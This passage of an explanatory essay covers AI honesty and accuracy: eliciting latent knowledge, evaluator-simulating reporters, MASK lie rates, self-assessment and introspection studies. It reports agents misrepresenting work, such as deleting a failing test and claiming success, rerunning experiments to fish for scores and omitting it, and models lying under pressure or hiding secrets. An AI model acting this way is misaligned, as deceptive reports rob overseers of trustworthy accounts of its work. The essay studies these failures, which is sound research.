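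The researchers would need comparison models, some with a changed belief and some only performing one, tested on the same measures. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) suggests how to build them. Its researchers trained some models on instructions to answer as if a false outcome were true and never admit otherwise, and others on a coherent account of a world in which it had happened. Training on the instructions caused some wider misalignment, and training on the coherent account caused a different amount. A test of feedback training should therefore also check whether rewarding statements that a model represents as false changes its behavior elsewhere.

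The most informative measurement would come from a task that nobody rates. The researchers could give each model a limited time to find security flaws and let it choose between old programs and rewritten ones. A model that believes rewrites are safer should search the old programs first. Suppose the original model spends half its time on each, and the model trained on feedback recommends rewrites in 95% of its advice. If the feedback-trained model still divides its time evenly and its probe results haven't changed, training has changed only its statements. If it spends 80% of its time on the old programs, as the model trained on the coherent account does, it has adopted the raters' mistaken belief.

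The existing evidence suggests that the model would still disbelieve the claim it confidently rejects, as it did with the mistaken users' trivia. It could easily come to believe the uncertain claim, since in the experiments with planted facts, models came to believe plausible falsehoods much more readily than ones that contradicted what they already knew.

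## What accurate beliefs would and would not do for eliciting latent knowledge

When feedback training changes what a model says but not what it believes, the model has information that its users can't get by asking. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to report what it knows even though its trainers can't check every answer. A solution would let people find out what a system believes, but whether they also learned what is true would depend on how accurate those beliefs were.

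### The vault and the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building with sensors and machinery that guard a diamond. The AI operating the machinery predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos would look just as good.

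The proposed remedy is a reporter, an added part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Trainers can teach it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can see what happened. They hope it will also answer honestly in the hard cases.

Two different reporters would have the same loss in this training. A direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's state that represent the diamond's location and converts them into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and answers with that. In the easy cases the person would be right, so both reporters give the same answers. After an undetectable theft, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

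Human error makes the problem worse. If the trainers mislabel 10 of 1,000 easy cases in a predictable way, training would favor the simulator, because it can match all 1,000 labels while the translator matches 990.

Christiano and colleagues tried to separate the two with better data. For instance, a person could run the vault, tamper with it in a way that other people would miss, and then label the case correctly. But a reporter could pass this test by simulating a more careful person who checks for every trick people can think of. It would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants might teach people the physics, but that could take far more computation than training the predictor.

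They also considered penalizing complexity, which seems to favor the translator because a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. However, translation gets harder as the predictor's picture of the world moves away from the human one, for example if it tracks atoms instead of objects. The simulator stays the same size, so at some point the penalty starts to favor it. Other researchers proposed penalizing reporters that would be useful for predicting people. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* replies that training could find a scrambled simulator, which is no use for predicting people but still answers questions as they would.

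### What counts as an honest answer

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem mathematically with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and separate symbols mark chance events, an agent's decisions and the utility that its training rewards. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent can observe that fact when it decides.

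They use one diagram for the real environment and another for the environment as the agent believes it to be. Suppose someone asks about a variable Y, and the agent has observed o. The answer y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where Pr_A is the agent's own probability. An honest answer is thus the agent's best guess.

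This definition leaves out confidence. A coding agent that estimates a 10% chance that a command will destroy a database can honestly answer "no" when a developer asks whether the command will do so. The developer would do better to ask for the probability.

An honest answer can also be false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of two football referees who must decide whether a player is offside. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their mistakes, but nobody in his position could have done better. The other makes a bad call because he wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes and ignores their reports, which are always correct. Both referees are honest, and a perfect elicitation method would reproduce both mistakes.

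Suppose an infallible video review rewards a referee for each correct call. He expects the most reward from the call he thinks is most likely to be correct, so he has an incentive to be honest even if he is misinformed. Similarly, trainers don't need to see an AI's beliefs to give it correct feedback.

Honest and truthful answers coincide completely if, in addition, the agent's observations are enough to settle the answer and the agent performs close to optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment. Friedl and colleagues prove this from Richens and Everitt's theorem that such an agent has a nearly correct causal model, so their result has the same limits as that theorem. Anyone who uses the result to infer that an honest answer is true relies on a strong form of the view that capability brings accurate beliefs.

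### Why correct feedback isn't enough

Real trainers can't observe everything they want to ask about, so their feedback reflects their best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove that if trainers make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that maximizes its reward will be dishonest. Suppose the coding agent puts an 80% chance on a patch having a security hole, and a 90% chance on the reviewers judging it safe. If it gets 1 point for agreeing with them, answering "safe" earns it 0.9 points on average and answering "unsafe" earns it 0.1.

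Unpredictable mistakes do less harm. If the reviewers know the truth but reverse 20% of their verdicts at random, "unsafe" earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and "safe" earns 0.32, so the honest answer still earns more.

The impossibility theorem concerns trainers who make no mistakes in training but would make one in some situation outside training. Friedl and colleagues assume that the training method depends only on the agent's behavior, and that it may produce any agent that behaves optimally in training. They prove that such a method can fail to produce an honest agent and instead produce one that simulates the evaluator.

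The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the answer that the evaluator would give. The evaluator is always right in training, so an agent with either goal gives the same answers there and gets a perfect score. In the situation where the evaluator would be wrong, an agent with the second goal repeats the evaluator's mistake, even if its own model of the world is perfect. Adding more correct examples doesn't remove the problem unless they include the situations that would fool the evaluator.

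The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. Its strongest assumption is that training does not favor any agent over others that score equally well. Real training methods do favor some solutions, but developers would need a reason to think that theirs favors honesty. The theorem might not apply to a method that also uses the agent's internal states, and Friedl and colleagues suggest researching feedback of this kind.

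They also assume that the agent and its trainers divide the world into the same variables. If nothing in the vault's predictor corresponds to a diamond, there may be no belief about the diamond for an honest reporter to give.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it the quality each time, and later asking it for answers suited to an ideal evaluator. The model might learn how answers change as evaluation improves. But if even the best evaluators in training share a blind spot, the model could equally well learn that an ideal evaluator has it too.

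### What perfect elicitation would be worth

Consider yes-or-no questions. Let a be how often the system's beliefs are right, and e how often a method reports the belief instead of its opposite. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reported answer is right with probability

ae + (1 − a)(1 − e).

For a system whose beliefs are right 90% of the time, improving e from 80% to 100% raises the accuracy of the answers from 74% to 90%. If the beliefs are right 60% of the time, the same improvement raises accuracy only from 56% to 60%. If they are right 40% of the time, better elicitation lowers accuracy from 44% to 40%.

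If capability pressure favors accurate beliefs, eliciting what a highly capable system knows would tell people things they couldn't find out for themselves. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that navigates with laser measurements. Its operator sees the same measurements but can't interpret them, so the drone may know much more about an obstacle's shape. The vault's AI could likewise warn the owner about an attack that no person would have thought of.

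If capability pressure doesn't correct beliefs that training doesn't test, elicited answers are reliable only where outcomes have corrected the beliefs behind them. In an earlier example, a coding agent estimated a 1% risk that a quick patch would break another program, when the true risk was 20%. A reporter that perfectly conveyed the agent's beliefs would answer 1%. Suppose the quick patch saves an hour of work and the damage takes ten hours to repair. A developer who trusts the answer expects to save 0.9 hours on average but actually loses an hour on average.

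People most want elicitation for questions they can't check, but outcomes may still have tested the system's beliefs about them. If a thief swaps a diamond for a fake that later cracks on camera, a predictor that missed the swap will predict the wrong video, and training can correct it even if no person understands how the theft worked. But if the fake never looks any different, the video is the same whether or not the diamond is real. A predictor could then be wrong about which plans lose the diamond and still predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of elicitation only when the system knows the right one, so this error falls outside their problem even though the owner still loses the diamond.

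If capability pressure distorts beliefs, elicited answers may be biased in ways that serve the system's goals. A perfect reporter would answer 53% for the world model that gave a large reward a 53% chance when the true chance was 10%. An agent whose inflated estimate of demand made a rival firm retreat might advise its owner to build too large a factory, and a lie detector would find nothing wrong because the agent believes what it reports.

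Searching for a good plan makes errors in belief more dangerous under any of the three views. Suppose 100 plans each have a 50% chance of keeping the diamond safe, and the AI's estimates are off by 20 percentage points, equally often too high or too low. The AI will almost certainly choose a plan that it rates at 70%. An honest reporter would then give 70% for a plan whose real chance is 50%, even though the estimates were unbiased before the search.

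### What recent experiments recovered

Most elicitation experiments start with a model that has the right answer, or at least a known one, and test whether a method can find it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt. Simple probes still recovered the correct answers, including on problems harder than those used to fit the probes.

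*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The secret was a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. A smaller auditor model then tried to guess it using various methods. When the auditor questioned the models directly, the best methods succeeded over 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender. These methods used only the models' inputs and outputs, getting a model to complete a partly written text. Methods that read activations helped less, and nearly everything failed for the secret word. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret internally, so its activations reveal little.

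In the gender experiment, training made one version of the model treat every user as female. A method that recovers "female" from that version counts as a success even when the user is male, because the goal is to recover what the model believes, whether or not it is true.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, elicited answers without any human labels. Their algorithm searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together according to the model. It maximizes

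α × Σ log P(label i | example i and all the other labels) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search begins with a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time.

On tests of mathematics and common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues also had Llama models judge which of two blog posts a man had written. The models were right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. Models trained on correct labels also reached 80%, so the remaining errors probably came from limits of the model or the text rather than from the elicitation.

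The algorithm did no better than chance when the "right" answer was that poems mentioning the sun are better, because the model didn't already judge poems that way. The algorithm finds a concept the model already uses coherently. A model with a coherent but mistaken view of a subject could therefore produce labels as consistent with each other as true ones.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods under less favorable conditions, along with methods that are trained on easy questions and then applied to hard ones. None was reliable. On claims from a fact-checking website, most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Other tests used training sets in which 99% or all of the computer commands were safe, as could happen in practice, or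 mixed mathematics with political value judgments to see whether the methods would be less confident about the value judgments. Combining several methods helped only partly.

*MechELK* (2026) reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. In some of the remaining cases, the method may have missed knowledge that better elicitation could find, while in others the model may have had no correct belief to find.

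Some developers train models to censor certain subjects. These models provide a more natural test because no experimenter planted the secret. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that asking a censored model to classify its own answer was a strong way to detect lies, and that probes were an alternative that needed less computation. General honesty training slightly improved this self-classification in one of two models.

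Researchers can also train a second model to read the first one's activations and answer questions about them in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) applied this to tasks such as extracting a secret word. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. So if an oracle doesn't mention a theft, the model may not represent one, or the oracle may be unable to read that part of the model's activations.

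### Checking accuracy as well as honesty

The most direct check on accuracy is to record a system's elicited probabilities and score them once the outcomes are known. Friedl and colleagues discuss proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, under which a forecaster gets its best average score by reporting its real probabilities. They point out that these rules don't solve the elicitation problem, which requires honesty even after the rewards stop. Scoring can still measure how accurate the beliefs are.

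In the example of the quick patch, an honest reporter answers 1%. Suppose a human simulator answers 5% because the reviewers would guess that. If the true risk is 20%, the honest reporter's average Brier score is about 0.20 and the simulator's is about 0.18, where lower is better. The dishonest reporter is more accurate because the reviewers know more than the agent does. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a reporter is honest, and a test of honesty wouldn't reveal that the 1% is wrong.

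Suppose an agent believes that a quick patch has a 1% risk of failing, when the true risk is 20%. A few dozen outcomes would reveal the error. Over 30 patches, the agent would expect 0.3 failures on average, but about six would occur. The developer could then read "1%" as 20% for patches of this kind, though that correction may not work for other kinds.

The direction of a system's errors would help show whether its beliefs are wrong because training left them untested or because they are wishful. Untested estimates should be too high on some subjects and too low on others, while wishful ones should lean toward whatever training rewarded. Developers could check for this difference by scoring predictions about events that matter to the system's goals separately from other predictions.

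When real outcomes would come too late, developers can create cases with known answers, much as Christiano and colleagues suggested for the vault. A security team could hide 100 flaws that ordinary reviewers miss in a set of programs and ask the reporter where they are. If it identifies only 20, either the agent didn't know about the other 80 or the reporter failed to pass that knowledge on. The agent's work could help show which. If the agent avoids the faulty code when nobody has asked about flaws, it probably knew about them. If it builds on that code as though it were sound, even a perfect reporter would have called the code safe.

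## When an honest AI system reports a false belief

An agent that builds on faulty code because it believes the code is sound will also tell its developer that the code is sound. This report is honest but false. Dishonesty and error need different remedies, and they are hardest to tell apart when an agent reports on itself.

### One false sentence, three possible causes

Suppose the coding agent says "the patch works" and the patch fails. The agent may be lying: it represents the patch as faulty and is trying to convince the developer that it works. It may be indifferent to the truth and end every job with this sentence because training rewarded it, much as the shopping assistant in "Machine Bullshit" learned to promise features regardless of what it believed. Or it may be making a sincere misreport because it believes the patch works.

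If the sincere agent found a failing test, it would say so. The liar and the indifferent agent would still say that the patch works. The liar would also have a reason to hide the test result, while the indifferent agent might leave it in plain view.

Honesty training rewards an agent when its statements match its beliefs. An agent that sincerely reports a false belief already earns the full reward, so this training doesn't correct the error. For example, suppose an agent says "the patch works" about 100 patches, 65 of which are faulty. If it believes that 15 of the faulty patches are faulty and that the other 50 work, perfect honesty would remove 15 false statements and leave 50. Training could even add sincere errors, since an agent can also make its beliefs match its statements by coming to believe what it says.

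Developers could instead penalize every false statement, whatever the agent believes. That could correct the other 50, but only if someone finds out which patches fail.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Many honesty tests check only whether a model's answers are true, so a model can look more honest just by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately on about 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement. Other prompts ask about the claim neutrally three times. For yes-or-no claims, two indirect questions also check whether the model's answers are consistent.

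The answer a model gives consistently when asked neutrally counts as its belief. An example counts as a lie if the model contradicts that belief under pressure, and as an inaccuracy if the belief itself is wrong. Evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The most capable models tended to have accurate beliefs on over 70% of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. The rank correlation between training compute and accuracy was 0.87, and the correlation between compute and honesty was −0.60.

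The second correlation may exaggerate the effect of scale on honesty. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, and an answer can count as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 50% of the examples and lies on 60% of those, while a large model has them on 90% and lies on 50% of those. The large model lies less often when it has a consistent belief, but it lies on 45% of all examples, compared with 30% for the small model. Ren and colleagues attribute differences in honesty largely to design decisions and fine-tuning.

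MASK doesn't fully separate lying from indifference, either. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six kinds of pressure, including a request to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that complies may just be matching the draft. Some evidence suggests that models register what they have done, though. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

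The lie rates from early 2025 are a poor guide to what training can now achieve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) cite MASK as a public benchmark that makes deception measurable. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce deception and nine other failures. The best methods reduced the failures significantly, including on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, and beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Such a search needs a benchmark that detects the failure. MASK counts a model as honest if it sincerely believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure, so training the model to score higher on MASK's honesty measure wouldn't correct the belief.

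### Why beliefs about oneself are easily distorted

A new model's pretraining data contains thousands of documents that record the US poverty rate, but none that record how often the model's own patches will work, because the data predates the model. The model has to infer its abilities from text about people and earlier models. Task reward may not correct this inference, because the estimate often doesn't affect the reward the model receives (the missing-gradient argument).

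Motives are even harder to check. Suppose the agent picks a software library because it saw that library often in training, and the developer asks why. Raters can't see the real cause, and they may prefer "because it is the most secure" to "because it is familiar". Training would then reinforce the more appealing explanation, and the agent might come to believe it. Developers can also train a model to describe its character and feelings the way they prefer, without knowing whether those descriptions are accurate.

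People make similar mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes psychological experiments from the 1970s in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes. It also describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in a prompt. Models used the hints to choose their answers, but the hints appeared in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

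### Predicting one's own success

An agent's success rate is one of the few facts about it that researchers can easily check. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 Python problems before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling problems they could solve from ones they couldn't.

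The researchers then tested whether models act on these estimates. They offered each model nine contracts, which it could accept or decline. Accepting earned $1 if the model solved the problem and lost $1 if it failed. They chose the problems so that the model could solve about half. A model that puts its chance at 70% expects to gain 40 cents from a contract, but the average gain is about zero. The models made roughly rational decisions given their stated estimates, but did badly because those estimates were too high. This suggests that the models believed their estimates, since a model that knew its real chances and only wanted to impress would have stated high estimates and declined the contracts it expected to lose.

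Claude Sonnet 3.5 is a less clear case. After seeing some of its own failures, it accepted only about half of the contracts, which was the right share, but its stated estimates fell much less. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong risk aversion. The failures may also have changed the belief behind its choices more than they changed its stated estimates, in which case those estimates were no longer fully sincere.

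*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* compares models' confidence in finished patches with how often the patches worked. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent that wrote the patch estimated its chance of working. These estimates averaged 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the true rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Favoritism doesn't explain the gap. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and both were overconfident about their own and other models' patches.

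Estimates of success didn't reliably become more accurate as the work progressed. In the experiments by Barkan and colleagues, all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked through longer software tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty*, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its average estimate of the chance of success from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below the true rate. But its estimates fell at least as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed.

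Evidence on whether capability improves self-knowledge is mixed. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell steadily as Claude models became more capable, but showed no trend in the GPT and Llama families. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared models on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on the two sets by 13 and 15 percentage points. Two small, weaker models had larger gaps, with 22 and 24 points for Tmax-9B and 38 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder set, but by less than their success fell.

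### Reports that overstate the work

Agents also give false accounts of what they have already done. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review collections of files and compared their final reports with the record of their actions. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. Tosato deliberately makes no inference about intent. An agent could lose track of which files it opened, though that would be odd because the record is of its own actions.

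Severe cases seem much rarer in everyday use. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found serious misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. Its private reasoning mentioned the deletion, so the false report wasn't an honest mistake. Dongmei Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined false reports that agents later admitted to and sorted them into eleven types within four categories, the most common of which was overstated task success. A sample of admitted errors will tend to miss those an agent never recognizes.

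Some statements look more like indifference to the truth. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that said its work was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the existing method's was 3,395. It made such statements after changing code or starting a job, before checking any results.

The research group Epoch AI found a mixture of causes in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to invent a training method that would match a recent human invention neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reported inflated results.

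The agents had rerun nearly identical experiments and benefited from lucky variation. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's average. In the transcripts, both models recognized the problem, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Yet its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both models also presented the methods as more original than their own reasoning showed them to be.

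Owen and Bye don't settle how much of this was cheating, confusion or incoherence. It is hard to believe that the models were sincerely mistaken about the reruns, since the transcripts show that they had written down why the scores would be misleading. It is more plausible that they were confused about whether the methods were any good. The write-ups were also misleading mostly by omission, which MASK doesn't test because it counts only explicit falsehoods.

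### Training models to confess

If an agent knows that it cut corners, developers could reward it for saying so. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report after its main answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the report for honesty alone, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can collect a reward for turning themselves in and keep what they gained from the offense.

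In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without getting the counts right, then admitted in its confession that it had not complied. Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing 4.4% of the time on average. That figure appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations that the model didn't confess is higher. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

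OpenAI also trained a model against a weak judge. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the second reward.

OpenAI reports that almost all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. One would expect this if the training removes lies but leaves sincere misreports. For example, an agent that doesn't know its patch mishandles empty input won't report the bug, even if it is being honest.

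The judge may not know about the empty input either. OpenAI trains confessions without labels showing whether the model complied, on the assumption that a truthful account is easier to support with evidence than an invented one. An objection in the forum discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* is that a confession of "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the original work. If the judge can't find the flaw, it will reward the sincere agent and the liar equally. If a more capable model had learned which omissions nobody notices, it would also be hard to show that a missed confession came from confusion.

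### Whether models can observe their own states

A model could accurately report its inner states if it had some access to them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for such access by adding the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and asking whether it noticed anything. Models sometimes detected the addition and named the concept. Some could also distinguish text they had intended to write from text others had inserted into their answers. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, generally did best, but post-training also affected the results.

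*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria from Lindsey's work to define an introspective report. Suppose the coding agent reports that it feels unsure about a patch. The report is introspective only if the agent has that state, changing the state would change the report, and the state influences the report within the network rather than through text the agent has already written. The agent must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just put the state into words. The study changed models' activations without changing the visible text and found that this affected their reports.

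*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that Lindsey's conclusion is too strong. It counts a report as introspective only if the report depends on information that the input alone doesn't provide and on a representation of the model's own processing. A model that detects something odd and produces the most active concept might not meet the second requirement.

Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether models have special access to themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on the same behavioral data. But when Song and colleagues asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, each model's judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

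An agent with perfect introspection could still be wrong about its abilities. It could correctly report that it feels 73% confident in its software patches when only 35% of them work. Whether a patch works depends on the patch and the software as well as the agent's state, so the agent has to learn its success rate from results.

### Telling misrepresentation from poor self-assessment

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often skipped parts and claimed to have finished. But when he asked whether they had followed the full instructions, they typically said at once that they had not. In another case, an agent ran a setup script, saw error messages and reported that the job was done, then readily acknowledged the failure when he asked. A reader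 asked in reply how anyone could tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it.

A direct question is a good start, but an admission has two weaknesses as evidence. First, the agent may treat the question as a hint that something is wrong, so the observer should also ask about finished jobs. An agent that admits to gaps in 90% of unfinished jobs and 5% of finished ones can tell them apart, but one that admits to gaps in 90% of both is only agreeing with what the question seems to imply. Second, the question may prompt the agent to check its work for the first time. In *Agentic Uncertainty*, an ordinary reviewer gave one faulty patch an 85% chance of working, while a reviewer told to look for bugs found the flaw and gave it 25%. The first reviewer could have found the flaw but probably hadn't looked, so its estimate may well have been sincere.

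The agent's records are better evidence of what it knew when it wrote its report. If the transcript contains the failing test and the agent discusses it, a later claim of success is hard to explain as an honest mistake. If the transcript contains no sign of the flaw, poor self-assessment is a better explanation, though the agent may have noticed the flaw without writing it down.

Bets can help here too, with the limits described earlier. If an agent tells its developer that a patch has a 73% chance of working but would rather bet on a fair coin than on the patch, the agent was probably not sincere when it reported 73%.

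Asking the agent why it made a false claim is less useful. When Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 about a time limit it had invented, it said that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He doubts that the model's introspective access made this answer much more informative than another AI's reading of the transcript.

### Reports about consciousness and welfare

Researchers have no agreed way to check statements such as "I am conscious" or "this task distresses me". In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) note that people usually link human self-reports to consciousness. They accept as minimal introspection a case in which a language model correctly inferred its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, but they presume that no conscious experience accompanied it. So even a verified report about an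 inner state may not be evidence of consciousness, and a model trained either to claim feelings or to deny them could be sincerely wrong.

### How far to trust self-reports

If capability pressure makes beliefs accurate, agents' estimates of their own abilities should improve as they take on work where misjudging those abilities does harm. An agent deciding when to ask for help, for example, must estimate how likely it is to fail. The trend among Claude models supports this view, but the contracts show that a model can keep overestimating itself after repeated failures.

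If training corrects only the beliefs it tests, how much we trust an AI's report should depend on its subject. A coding agent might deserve trust when it reports whether its patches pass tests, but much less when it predicts whether they will cause problems next month or explains why it chose one design over another. Its accuracy about test results would be little evidence of its accuracy about the other two.

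If capability pressure produces useful distortions, an AI system's self-reports should err in the direction that training rewarded. Users would then have reason to trust an agent's praise of its own work less than its admissions of failure. This might not hold for a model rewarded for admitting faults, since it could learn to admit too many.

Results can justify more trust in an agent's reports about its ability, because developers can use those results to correct its estimates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, *Agentic Uncertainty* found that a simple statistical correction reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to 1. But the correction didn't help distinguish working patches from faulty ones. A working patch still received a higher estimate than a faulty one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

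Asking several models doesn't solve this problem if they are all too optimistic. In 87% of cases, the three models in that study made the same prediction, before any work began, about whether an attempt would succeed. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Training on outcomes can provide information that adjusting an agent's stated confidence afterward can't. Before training, one small agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the start of every task in a set of 64 when it used its most likely wording. Because the answer was always the same, no adjustment to it could show which tasks the agent would fail. Rewarding agents for accurate confidence taught them to distinguish likely successes from likely failures much better.

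Reports about motives and inner states need a different check, because no later result will show whether they were right. The best available test is to change the state and see whether the report changes with it. If an agent says it chose a library for its security, researchers could vary how secure and how familiar the libraries are and see which change alters its choice. If only familiarity affects the choice, the agent's explanation is false, even if it is sincere.
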